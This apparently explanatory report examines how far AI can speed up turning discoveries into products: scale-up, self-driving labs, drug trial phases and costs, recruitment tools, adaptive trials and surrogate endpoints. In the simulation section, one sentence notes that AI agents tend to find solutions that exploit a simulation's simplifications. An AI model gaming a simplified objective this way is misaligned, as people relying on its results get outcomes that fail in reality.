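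The next step is scale-up, which is harder than using a bigger pot. A vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface. Each litre therefore has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat or take in oxygen, and a reaction that worked in a flask can overheat or suffocate. The protein experiment ran into a small version of this problem. All the vessels in this table held the same 20 microlitres:

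| Vessel | Surface per volume (mm² per mm³) | Yield of the cheapest recipe (grams per litre) | Yield of the most balanced recipe (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384-well plate | 1 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 96-well plate | 3 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 2-millilitre tube | 5 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The robots searched for recipes in 384-well plates, but the price of $422 a gram applies only to the tubes. Of Smith and colleagues' six top recipes, the one with the lowest yield in the plates was the cheapest in tubes. A robotic search can therefore rank candidates wrongly for the conditions that matter, so somebody has to test the best ones again at each larger scale. Some self-driving laboratories do part of this work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that one called Rainbow carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals and then increased production 30-fold.

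The next step is process validation, which means proving that the full-scale process gives the right product every time. Drug companies have traditionally done this by making three full-scale batches in a row. If each takes four weeks to make and test, the three take 12 weeks. Under international guidelines, a company applying for approval of a new medicine should also submit 12 months of storage data, along with six months of data at a higher temperature. Robots can take the samples, but they can't shorten the 12 months. The storage tests need not delay the product, though, because a company can run them during the trials in patients.

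The last step may be building a new plant. Tesla broke ground on its battery factory in Nevada in June 2014 and began making cells there in January 2017. Its car factory in Shanghai took less than a year from groundbreaking to the first deliveries, in 2019. The factories are of different kinds, but the contrast suggests that construction time depends a good deal on design, permits and the number of workers on site.

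Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the search for a substance takes half a year, process chemistry and testing one year, scale-up and validation a year and a half, and construction two and a half years. An instant search would save only 9 per cent of the total of five and a half years. A search that found a substance existing plants could make would save all of the construction time, which is five times as much. AI might therefore help manufacturing most at the search stage, by including ease of production among the search criteria, though this would narrow the choice of substances.

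### Can simulation replace experiments?

Fast calculation can make some experiments unnecessary. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have a model that predicts within minutes which compounds, including unwanted impurities, will form when certain solids are heated. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* that the model could eventually spare laboratories some trial and error.

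Prediction can also shorten an ageing test. Engineers normally learn how many charges a battery will survive by charging it repeatedly until it wears out. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a study by Attia that predicted the lifespan from the first charging cycles. The study screened 224 ways of fast charging in 16 days, then ran further tests to validate the results. The batteries still aged at the same rate, but most of the cycles were no longer needed. This method works only where early measurements reliably predict the final result, and learning that relationship requires data from batteries that did wear out.

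Models in other fields also need physical data. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in seconds, but Duraisamy guesses that generating the data behind it took doctoral students about 100,000 years of work. Materials science has less data to build on. *Materials AI Is Advancing Fast, but One Big Piece Is Still Missing* (Osama, 2026) describes a review of 58 new AI models for the field, 52 of which used only one type of data. Published papers rarely include failed experiments, so a model trained on them learns little about what doesn't work. Self-driving laboratories can help because they routinely record their failures.

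*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues for using simulations as filters before experiments, not as substitutes for them. Simulations simplify the world, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit the simplification. A crop that resists drought in a simulation still has to grow for one or more seasons in different climates. Researchers can run those trials at the same time, but they can't shorten the growing season.

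The paper proposes a market for the experiments that remain. Contract research companies already carry out experiments for others, and automated laboratories can offer experiments as services that an AI agent orders through software. Agents would weigh the expected value of each experiment against its cost, start with small tests and pay for larger ones only if the results justified it. Laboratories could also sell data on failed experiments, which would keep others from repeating them.

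Ginkgo's laboratory shows that the technical part can work, at least for one standard procedure, since GPT-5 ordered experiments and received the data in a fixed format. A market would give small teams access to robots they couldn't afford to buy and keep expensive instruments busy, but it wouldn't add capacity by itself. If AI agents propose experiments faster than laboratories can run them, prices will rise, and the bottleneck will ease only as fast as investors build more laboratories.

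## Why do clinical trials set the pace for AI-discovered medicines?

Only clinical trials in people can show whether a substance that blocks a protein or cures a mouse in the laboratory also helps patients. By OpenAI's figures, these trials take up more than half of the time between the start of research and approval. Finding candidates faster does not shorten the trials. By late 2026, no medicine discovered by AI had full approval in the United States.

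### From target to approval

Developers usually start with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that they believe plays a part in a disease. They look for a substance that acts on it, improve that substance and test it in cells and animals. In the United States, the company then files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can start testing in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) relays the FDA's outline of the three phases that follow:

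| Phase | People | Duration | What doctors want to know | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Is it better than the alternative, and safe in many people? | 25% to 30% |

At the upper end of these ranges, the three phases last almost seven years. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also gives seven years as typical. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a much longer average for cancer drugs, 10.8 years.

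Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for the three phases gives an overall success rate of about 6 per cent, which is probably too low. Jack Scannell, a former pharmaceutical analyst who now runs a biotech company, told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that around 90 per cent of projects fail in people. The cancer review gives historical pass rates of 40 to 65 per cent for Phase 1 and about 40 per cent for Phase 2. On both its figures and the FDA's, somewhat more than a fifth of candidates reach Phase 3, so between 40 and 50 per cent of those must pass for a tenth to succeed overall. The calculations in this section therefore use the FDA's pass rates for the first two phases and 43 per cent for the third.

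Cost estimates vary even more. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by a biotech investor, reports a range from $161 million to $4.54 billion per approved drug. Analysts disagree about whether to include failed projects and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. A 2024 report for the US health department, which counted only direct spending, attributed 7 per cent of the total to laboratory and animal work and about 68 per cent to the three phases of trials. The remaining quarter included studies after approval.

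The 7 per cent figure understates what discovery costs, because most candidates fail before they reach Phase 3, the expensive last phase. Laboratory and animal work costs about $12 million per candidate, and a Phase 3 study costs about $90 million. If 10 per cent of candidates succeed, a company pays for laboratory work on ten candidates per success, or $120 million, but for only 2.3 Phase 3 studies, or about $210 million. Free discovery would therefore save a substantial sum, but trials would still cost more than that.

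### What only people can show

In Phase 1, doctors learn how the human body absorbs and breaks down a substance, and how much of it people can tolerate. Animals are only a rough guide to this. A small trial can't rule out rare harms. If none of 100 people has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100, but if none of 3,000 people has it, the rate is unlikely to exceed 1 in 1,000. This is partly why Phase 3 trials need many participants.

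Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of the idea behind the medicine. A molecule may block its target as intended, yet the patient gets no better because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. Improving the molecule cannot fix that. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* cites an analysis by Arrowsmith in which lack of efficacy caused 51 per cent of failures in Phase 2 and 66 per cent in Phase 3, where safety caused only 21 per cent.

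A treatment that helps in Phase 2 can still fail in Phase 3, where it often has to beat the best existing treatment in a wider range of patients. If doctors expect an advantage half as large, the trial needs four times as many patients to detect it, because quadrupling the number of patients only halves the random variation in the average result.

### The record up to December 2026

An analysis presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026, as described by IntuitionLabs, counted 117 AI-enabled medicines from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, but only eight had completed Phase 2. *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker* has a wider count of more than 173 programmes in early 2026, with about 94 in Phase 1, 56 in Phase 2 and 15 in Phase 3. It gives no method, and the figures for the three phases add up to only 165, so they are at best a rough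 guide.

These are the candidates closest to approval in AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, which its editors last checked on 18 November:

| Candidate | Disease | What AI did | Stage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Phase 3 since January 2026 | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
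| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 since September 2026 | Results in about October 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results so far among AI-discovered medicines. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020. Even if the FDA approves it on schedule, the path from known molecule to medicine on sale will have taken six or seven years, and faster discovery could not have shortened that time.

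The evidence for rentosertib is more limited. Its Phase 2a trial (an early, small form of Phase 2) had only 71 patients, spread across placebo and different doses. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on placebo. The Phase 3 trial will treat about 320 people for a year. Insilico expects the main results about three years after the first patient's first dose, so each patient's treatment takes up only a third of that time. Generate expects enrolment of the 1,572 patients for its two asthma trials to take about two years.

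Other candidates have already failed or stopped:

- *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well. BenevolentAI cut its workforce by 30 per cent when its lead drug disappointed.
- Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early-stage trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*
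- Recursion shelved three more prospective drugs in May 2025 after merging with Exscientia, Fortune (2025) reports. The company called the decision "data-driven".

These failures show that AI has not removed the usual risk, though they aren't evidence that it is worse than older methods, since about nine in ten conventional candidates fail too. Investment has also come well before human trials. Newsroom America reports that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, had not started any when it raised $5 billion in November 2026.

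### What counts as an AI-discovered drug?

There is no agreed standard for how much AI a project must use for its medicine to count as AI-discovered. A company can apply the term even if it used AI for only one step, whether suggesting a target, designing a molecule or predicting how that molecule will behave.

Nimbus found zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and it aimed the drug at a target researchers already knew. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". FDA approval would be good evidence that computers can help chemists find an excellent molecule, but weak evidence that AI can tell which targets matter. Rentosertib is a better test of that, because Insilico says generative AI found both the target and the molecule, and one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked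 the target to fibrosis before.

AI can also shape a treatment without discovering a drug in the usual sense. In a Phase 3 trial by Moderna and Merck, for example, AI chooses the tumour targets for each patient (Primack and Rychlewski, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026).

### What the early success rates show

A 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the historical rate, while about 40 per cent passed Phase 2, the same as for other drugs. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and Phase 2 begins to test whether the drug works. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets this as a sign that AI is good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties but does not yet make it more likely that acting on the target will help the patient.

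Even a real improvement in Phase 1 would give patients more medicines only if hospitals could run more Phase 2 trials. If 85 per cent of candidates pass Phase 1 instead of 52 per cent, the middle of the historical range, the same number of candidates can yield 1.6 times as many medicines. But each Phase 2 trial still has the same chance of success, so producing those extra medicines would require 1.6 times as many trials.

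The Phase 1 results may also reflect the choice of projects. According to the cancer review, Andreas Bender and colleagues argued in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026 that most AI-derived programmes involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely to begin with. A fair comparison would match each AI candidate with a conventional one for the same target, and the published averages don't do this.

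The Phase 2 success rate is too uncertain to support either side. If 4 out of 10 candidates pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. It would take nearly 50 completed trials to distinguish a true rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent with reasonable confidence. If the tracker's count of about 56 candidates in Phase 2 in early 2026 is correct, there could be enough results within a few years.

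However, a higher Phase 2 success rate would not by itself show that many more diseases have a good treatment. Companies could raise the rate by copying medicines that already work, because a new drug for a proven target is more likely to succeed.

### Better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

Before AI, people expected many other technologies to transform drug discovery. In 2012 Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Over the same period, scientists learned to sequence DNA cheaply, work out the structures of proteins and screen huge collections of compounds by machine.

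Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has stopped falling and has been roughly flat since 2010. The Century of Biology says that the decline continues, but it relies on Scannell's work, so Scannell's own account is the better guide. The Century of Biology also puts approvals at around 50 a year, with no meaningful increase.

Scannell's main explanation is that laboratory models are poor predictors of what will happen in patients. Nearly every candidate that fails in people had worked in cells and animals. Scannell measures this by predictive validity, the correlation between a candidate's results in the model and its results in patients. A model with a correlation of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a correlation of 0 is useless. According to Scannell, raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds.

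A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a laboratory screens many compounds and picks the one with the highest score. Both the score and the benefit to patients follow a bell curve, and we measure each in standard deviations above the average compound. The expected benefit is then:

benefit of the chosen compound = correlation × its score in the laboratory

| Compounds screened | Expected top score | Benefit at a correlation of 0.4 | Benefit at a correlation of 0.5 |
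|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.94 | 2.43 |

Screening 10,000 compounds with the better model works about as well as screening a million with the worse one. The top score rises slowly as more compounds are screened, because exceptional compounds are rare, whereas the benefit rises in direct proportion to the correlation. The exact tradeoff depends on the size of the screen. For example, going from 100 compounds to 10,000 helps as much as raising the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.6.

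AI that generates and screens more compounds therefore gains little if it relies on the same poor models. In Scannell's words, it "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". Scannell is more hopeful about companies that first build a test that captures the right human biology and then use AI to get more out of it. Few companies have a strong reason to build such tests, because competitors learn which target a company chose once it publishes early trial results, and can then copy that choice without paying to build the test.

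The rival explanation is that trials became more expensive. The Century of Biology, drawing on the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, calls the rising cost of clinical development the main driver of Eroom's law. George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, says a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost up to $500,000 per patient. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase.

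The two explanations answer different questions. The number of drugs per dollar is the yield divided by the cost per candidate:

drugs per dollar = share of candidates that succeed ÷ cost per candidate

According to Lubroth's summary of the 2012 paper, clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years. If so, the fall in new drugs per dollar of R&D must come mostly from higher costs. So many new tools failed to raise the success rate and offset those costs because laboratory models were poor.

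Scannell's other causes also mostly concern costs. Regulators became more cautious after the thalidomide disaster, and companies got used to spending heavily when profits were high. Each new drug also has to beat a growing stock of cheap older ones, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. This makes success harder and trials larger, because it takes many patients to detect a small advantage. AI won't remove this problem, since every good medicine it helps discover will raise the standard for the next.

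### Why fewer failures matter so much

Bender and colleagues also modelled the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages of drug development, as co-author David Shaywitz explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Raising the clinical success rate, especially around Phase 2, had the greatest benefit. Yet much AI work is on the early search for molecules, where data are plentiful and the problems are easier to model. Bender and colleagues call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

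According to Szalay, writing for the OECD, Bender and Cortés-Ciriano calculated in 2021 that lowering the failure rate by 20 per cent at every step, for example from 30 to 24 per cent, would halve the cost of a project. Saving money on experiments mattered more than avoiding failures only in the earliest stages.

The same 20 per cent cut, applied to one phase at a time, has these effects on 1,000 candidates that enter Phase 1:

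| Change | Phase 1 yield | Phase 2 yield | Phase 3 yield | Successful medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 33% | 43% | 99 |
| 20% fewer failures in Phase 1 | 76% | 33% | 43% | 108 |
| 20% fewer failures in Phase 2 | 70% | 46% | 43% | 140 |
| 20% fewer failures in Phase 3 | 70% | 33% | 54% | 126 |
| 20% fewer failures in every phase | 76% | 46% | 54% | 192 |
| Phase 2 yield doubled | 70% | 66% | 43% | 199 |

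Cutting failures in Phase 2 would produce the most additional medicines because Phase 2 has the most failures to avoid. But this ranking depends on the yields used, and with the FDA's lower yield for Phase 3, cutting failures there would produce more medicines than cutting them in Phase 2.

Doubling the share of candidates that pass Phase 2 doubles the number of medicines per candidate, although no trial runs any faster. It also sends 462 candidates to Phase 3 instead of 231. If hospitals can't run that many large trials, companies can put half as many candidates into Phase 1 and get the same 99 medicines from half as many early trials. Either way, the additional candidates that pass Phase 2 must actually work. If companies just made Phase 2 easier to pass, the weak candidates would fail in Phase 3, where failure costs more.

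A higher success rate in trials can also shorten the wait for a treatment. Suppose one candidate for a disease enters trials every year with a 10 per cent chance of success. On average, the first to succeed will be the tenth. Raising the chance to 20 per cent would make it the fifth, so patients would get a medicine about five years sooner. By comparison, halving the length of a seven-year trial programme would save them three and a half years.

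Pfizer's goal, according to Newsroom America, is to take twice as many promising medicines successfully through late-stage trials. Its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says AI is already helping, but only gradually.

### More candidates or better ones?

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who invests in young biotech companies, expects AI to make the industry less productive before making it more productive. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his October 2026 argument. AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large research department. But the models learn from known biology and predict poorly outside it, so these teams produce ever more candidates for the same popular targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the top eight. The candidates will compete for safety tests, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and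 many will prove no better than existing treatments. Booth expects the problem to worsen for three to five years.

If 100 candidates for the same disease entered Phase 1, about 23 would reach Phase 3 at the usual success rates. If each of those 23 needed as many patients as Generate's two asthma trials, they would need about 36,000 patients in total. More funding can add trial sites, but the number of people with the disease still limits how many patients can enroll.

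Booth's argument has a precedent in a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that the newly sequenced human genome would flood the industry with unproven targets and raise failure rates and costs. Pearlman thinks the industry's later record seems to support that prediction. The comparison is imperfect because the genome supplied too many poorly understood targets, while Booth expects AI to supply too many molecules for well-understood ones. Those molecules may well pass their trials, and competition among them could give patients a better drug than the first to arrive. Booth accepts this, but the argument is mainly about investors' returns.

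Formation Bio, which uses AI to run clinical development, argues in *Uneven Frontiers* that discovered drugs are becoming abundant while development remains the bottleneck. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but others without one have reached it too. Scannell adds that when one part of the process becomes cheap, the firms that control the remaining bottleneck may collect most of the gain. Large drug companies, which can afford Phase 3 trials, could profit more from cheap discovery than the AI companies that lowered its cost.

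Optimists argue that AI will choose better targets, not just make more molecules. The Century of Biology notes that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic data support the way they work. Biologics, which are medicines made by living cells, such as antibodies, succeed about twice as often as small molecules. Deep Phenotype reports that AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and found that they often failed because it had chosen the wrong target, the wrong patients or a drug that did not reach the target in sufficient amounts. The company then began to check these points more strictly.

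These examples are good evidence that yield can rise, and they weaken any claim that nine in ten candidates must always fail, but they don't show that AI will raise yield. Genetics helps because it provides evidence from people. Someone born with a gene that doesn't work shows what happens when the body lacks the protein it codes for, which in effect provides part of a trial's results in advance. AI might find more such clues in genetic and medical records than human researchers have, and this seems to be its most promising way around Phase 2.

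Where no such clues exist, AI has to learn from trials. Shaywitz notes that AI does best when feedback is fast, cheap and trustworthy, but feedback on whether a new target matters to patients is none of these. Insilico's AI proposed a new target for lung fibrosis, but nobody will know until about 2029 whether blocking it helps patients over a full year. AI may therefore get better at designing molecules within months, while it gets better at identifying which new targets matter only as fast as trials deliver results.

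## How far can clinical trials be shortened?

Clinical development lengthened from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, even as AI spread through the drug industry (Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, 2026). Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase 1 unusually often, but finds no effect yet on overall speed.

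The time in a trial goes on four things, and different forces set the length of each:

| Part of a trial | Example of its length | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Up to 13 months for ethics approval and contracts | Law, and how hospitals and companies organise the work |
| Recruitment | 16.3 months | The supply of patients, and the time and willingness of patients and doctors |
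| Follow-up | Two weeks for a bladder infection, years for many cancers | Biology, and how much evidence regulators want |
| Analysis | Days to months | Organisation and computing |

Analysis is the easiest part of a trial for AI to shorten, but there is little time left to save. *Reproducibility in pharmacometrics applied in a phase III trial of BCG-vaccination* describes a COVID-19 trial whose team checked the data 41 times while patients were still taking part and could close the full database within five working days of the trial's end.

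Companies also lose time between trials, while they study one set of results and prepare the next phase. These gaps totalled about 17 months per programme in 2024, according to an announcement on Business Wire, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025. If recruitment took 16.3 months in each of the three phases, recruitment and gaps would account for about 69 of the 120 months. Halving both would make development 1.4 times as fast.

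### Before the first patient

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a plan to speed up the start of trials. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) gives these figures for a first trial in people:

| Step in the United States | Time |
|---|---|
| From requesting a meeting with the FDA to filing the IND | 380 days on average |
| Wait after filing the IND | 30 days |
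| Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals | Up to 13 months |

Together these steps can take about 800 days. The FDA's 30-day wait makes up less than 4 per cent of that, so abolishing it would save little time. Companies spend the 380 days testing the drug in animals and working out how to make it. But many do more than they need to, because the FDA has never made clear what it requires for Phase 1. Some submit more than six months of data on how well the drug keeps, when data covering the length of the trial would be enough.

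Australia puts the steps in a different order. *Beyond The IND Clock*, by Chew and Hauke, explains that an ethics committee reviews the trial first, and the company then notifies the regulator, which doesn't review the plan again. HHS says that trials there can start less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol, the detailed plan of the trial. The 70 days leave out the earlier preparation, so the American equivalent is only the last two rows of the table, or up to 14 months. HHS took the Australian figures from a paper by Novotech, which runs trials for drug developers, so they may show the system at its best.

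In China, about 220 days pass between requesting a meeting and getting permission to start a trial, according to a former FDA commissioner cited in Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*. Phase 1 can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China, according to FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Some of China's speed comes from more flexible rules for starting trials of certain advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, and HHS notes that oversight and quality control can suffer as a result.

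HHS wants to remove several delays to American trials at once. The FDA has published a list of manufacturing data that companies can submit later, and it plans to ask for fewer animal studies where they add little to safety. It is also considering requiring a single ethics review board to decide for every hospital in a trial, because at present dozens of boards may each review the same document. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their INDs, while the FDA reviews each part as it arrives. The institutions are also meant to start work on ethics review and hospital contracts during this time.

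HHS expects clearer requirements to save 6 to 12 months, but officials have applied that figure to different things. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports it as the saving from the manufacturing changes alone, while Fierce Biotech quotes the acting FDA commissioner applying it to all the agency's efforts on Phase 1. The pilot is too new to have tested this forecast. Ropes & Gray also notes that working with an outside institution takes time, which could cancel part of the gain.

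Chew and Hauke welcome the plan but think it focuses on the wrong delays. Getting a hospital ready to enrol patients often takes more than 160 days, against a recommended 90, and much of that time is spent negotiating budgets and contracts. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, told BioPharma Dive that the worst delays are "self-inflicted by the industry through suboptimal protocol design". QuantHealth has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but it is supported by a study for HHS, which found that companies could have wholly or partly avoided 45 per cent of changes to their protocols.

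AI could help with badly designed protocols by checking a draft against thousands of earlier trials. It could also write most of an application or a contract. But much of the start-up delay is time one organisation spends waiting for another, and Australia shortened that wait by changing the rules.

### Finding patients

AI can search medical records for suitable patients much faster than people can. *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, from Mass General Brigham, describes the best direct test. Researchers at the hospital group randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI or manual screening. In the same period, AI with a quick human check found 458 eligible patients, while manual screening found 284. Recruiters then telephoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them, and 35 people enrolled from the AI group and 19 from the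 manual group.

The lead researcher concluded that AI could almost halve recruitment time. But only 54 people enrolled, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3. The heart failure trial also aimed to put patients on the best available therapy, which is probably easier to agree to than an experimental drug.

*Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 20,707 cancer patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. An AI model read their notes for signs that the cancer was getting worse, then alerted their doctors to trials that matched the tumour's genes. Patients whose doctors got the alerts were no more likely to join a trial.

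In *From matching to facilitation* (2026), Yaacov, Levi and Peled say they think the obstacle to enrolment comes after a patient has been matched to a trial. They recruit cancer patients and build AI recruitment tools themselves. Explaining a trial and obtaining consent usually takes 60 to 90 minutes, but an appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients may also live too far away, fear being assigned to the comparison group, or not want extra scans and blood tests. AI could prepare the explanation, book the visits and sort out the insurance before the doctor brings up the trial, but nobody has yet shown how much this would increase enrolment.

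Matching isn't a solved problem either. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025) show what happened in a nine-month pilot in which AI predicted which patients would soon need a new treatment:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Genes matched a trial | 2,150 |
| AI judged them ready for a trial at least once | 525 |
| Still eligible after a nurse's review | 74 |
| Saw the trials team | 10 |
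| Enrolled | 5 |

The nurses rejected 86 per cent of the patients the AI proposed. Language models that read the whole record might do better. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that one of them, TrialGPT, cut screening time by 42.6 per cent in a user study, but nobody has shown the same gain in routine work. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies of such tools and found that 77 per cent were retrospective and fewer than half applied the tool to an actual trial.

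A recruitment tool can't increase the number of patients, however well it works. Yaacov and colleagues count more than 2,000 cancer drugs whose trials are competing for participants. If one trial recruits twice as fast, it finishes sooner, but if every trial for a rare cancer uses the same tool, they will mostly compete for the same people. Trials for common diseases could still recruit many more patients. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5 per cent of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70 per cent were willing to take part.

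### Trials that need fewer patients

A trial that needs fewer people fills sooner. In an adaptive trial, the researchers plan in advance to look at the results as they come in, and may then drop a dose that isn't working, move more patients to a better one, or stop early. The more often they check, the more likely it is that random variation will look like success. A worthless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single test at the usual threshold. If the researchers test five times and stop at the first pass, the chance rises to about 1 in 14, so they have to set a stricter threshold for each look.

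Trials can also share a protocol, and with it their hospitals, paperwork and comparison group. Suppose five drugs for the same disease each need 100 patients, plus 100 more on placebo. Five separate trials would need 1,000 people, while one trial with a common placebo group would need 600. A common placebo group would reduce the number of patients needed for the 23 asthma-like Phase 3 candidates in the last section from about 36,000 to about 19,000. However, rival companies would have to agree to have their drugs compared side by side, and one badly run placebo group would spoil the results for all of them.

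Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, shows how fast a shared trial can be. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. On 16 June, 89 days later, its leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. By then the trial had enrolled more than 11,500 people at over 175 hospitals. The main measure was survival after 28 days, so almost a third of the 89 days was follow-up that better organisation could not have shortened. RECOVERY had the advantage of testing a known drug, which needed no new Phase 1 trial, at a time when hospitals were full of patients with the same illness.

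Trials can also enrol fewer people by using past patients as the comparison group. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa, for a fatal childhood brain disease, after comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated ones from earlier records. This works when a disease follows a predictable course and the drug has a large effect. Otherwise, other differences between the two groups may be mistaken for an effect of the drug. In the 1980s and 1990s, women with breast cancer who had very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant seemed to live longer than earlier patients, but they had been healthier to begin with. Tens of thousands had the treatment before randomised trials found little or no gain in survival.

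AI offers a safer version. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each person in the trial would do on placebo, and this prediction is sometimes called a digital twin. The trial keeps a real placebo group, but the analysis subtracts the variation that the model could foresee. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, then:

patients needed = original number × (1 − r²)

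If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with patients' outcomes, the trial needs a quarter fewer patients, which could cut recruitment from 16 months to 12. Because patients are still assigned to the drug at random, a poor model saves little but doesn't bias the result. In 2022, European regulators accepted one such method for certain trials. Replacing the placebo group would save more, but any error in the model would then carry over into the result.

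The FDA is also moving towards approving drugs on one large trial plus supporting evidence, instead of the two trials it traditionally asked for. A worthless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two, so a single trial has to be more convincing. According to Ropes & Gray, the FDA asks in its June 2026 draft guidance for either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmation from elsewhere, such as trials of related drugs.

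Companies often run their two trials at the same time, so dropping one reduces costs and the number of patients needed more reliably than it saves time. It does save time when patients are scarce. For example, Generate might enrol its asthma patients in one year instead of two if it needed only one of its two trials. But Ropes & Gray notes that the FDA has already approved many drugs on one trial, so current figures already include part of this gain.

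### Measuring something sooner

The most direct way to shorten follow-up is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, for example, and tumour shrinkage for survival. A new HIV drug can lower the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, whereas waiting to see who develops AIDS would take years. In cancer, Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that using surrogates saves about 11 months compared with waiting for survival results.

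A surrogate can mislead even when it predicts very well who will fall ill. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A randomised trial then compared two of these drugs with placebo in about 1,500 patients. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 patients who took them died, compared with 26 on placebo. For a surrogate to work, changing it has to change the outcome, and only trials that measure both can establish that.

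In 2015, Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA had based on surrogates. Later trials showed longer survival for 5 of the drugs and no improvement for 18. The effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown after several years. Some of these drugs may have helped patients in other ways, but using surrogates often saved time by leaving the question of survival to later research, which did not always answer it.

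AI may find better surrogates in scans, blood proteins or the way people walk and speak. It would have to be trained on trials that ran to the end, just as the battery model that predicted lifespan from the first charges had to be trained on batteries that had worn out. Later trials of similar drugs could then be much shorter.

### How the COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months

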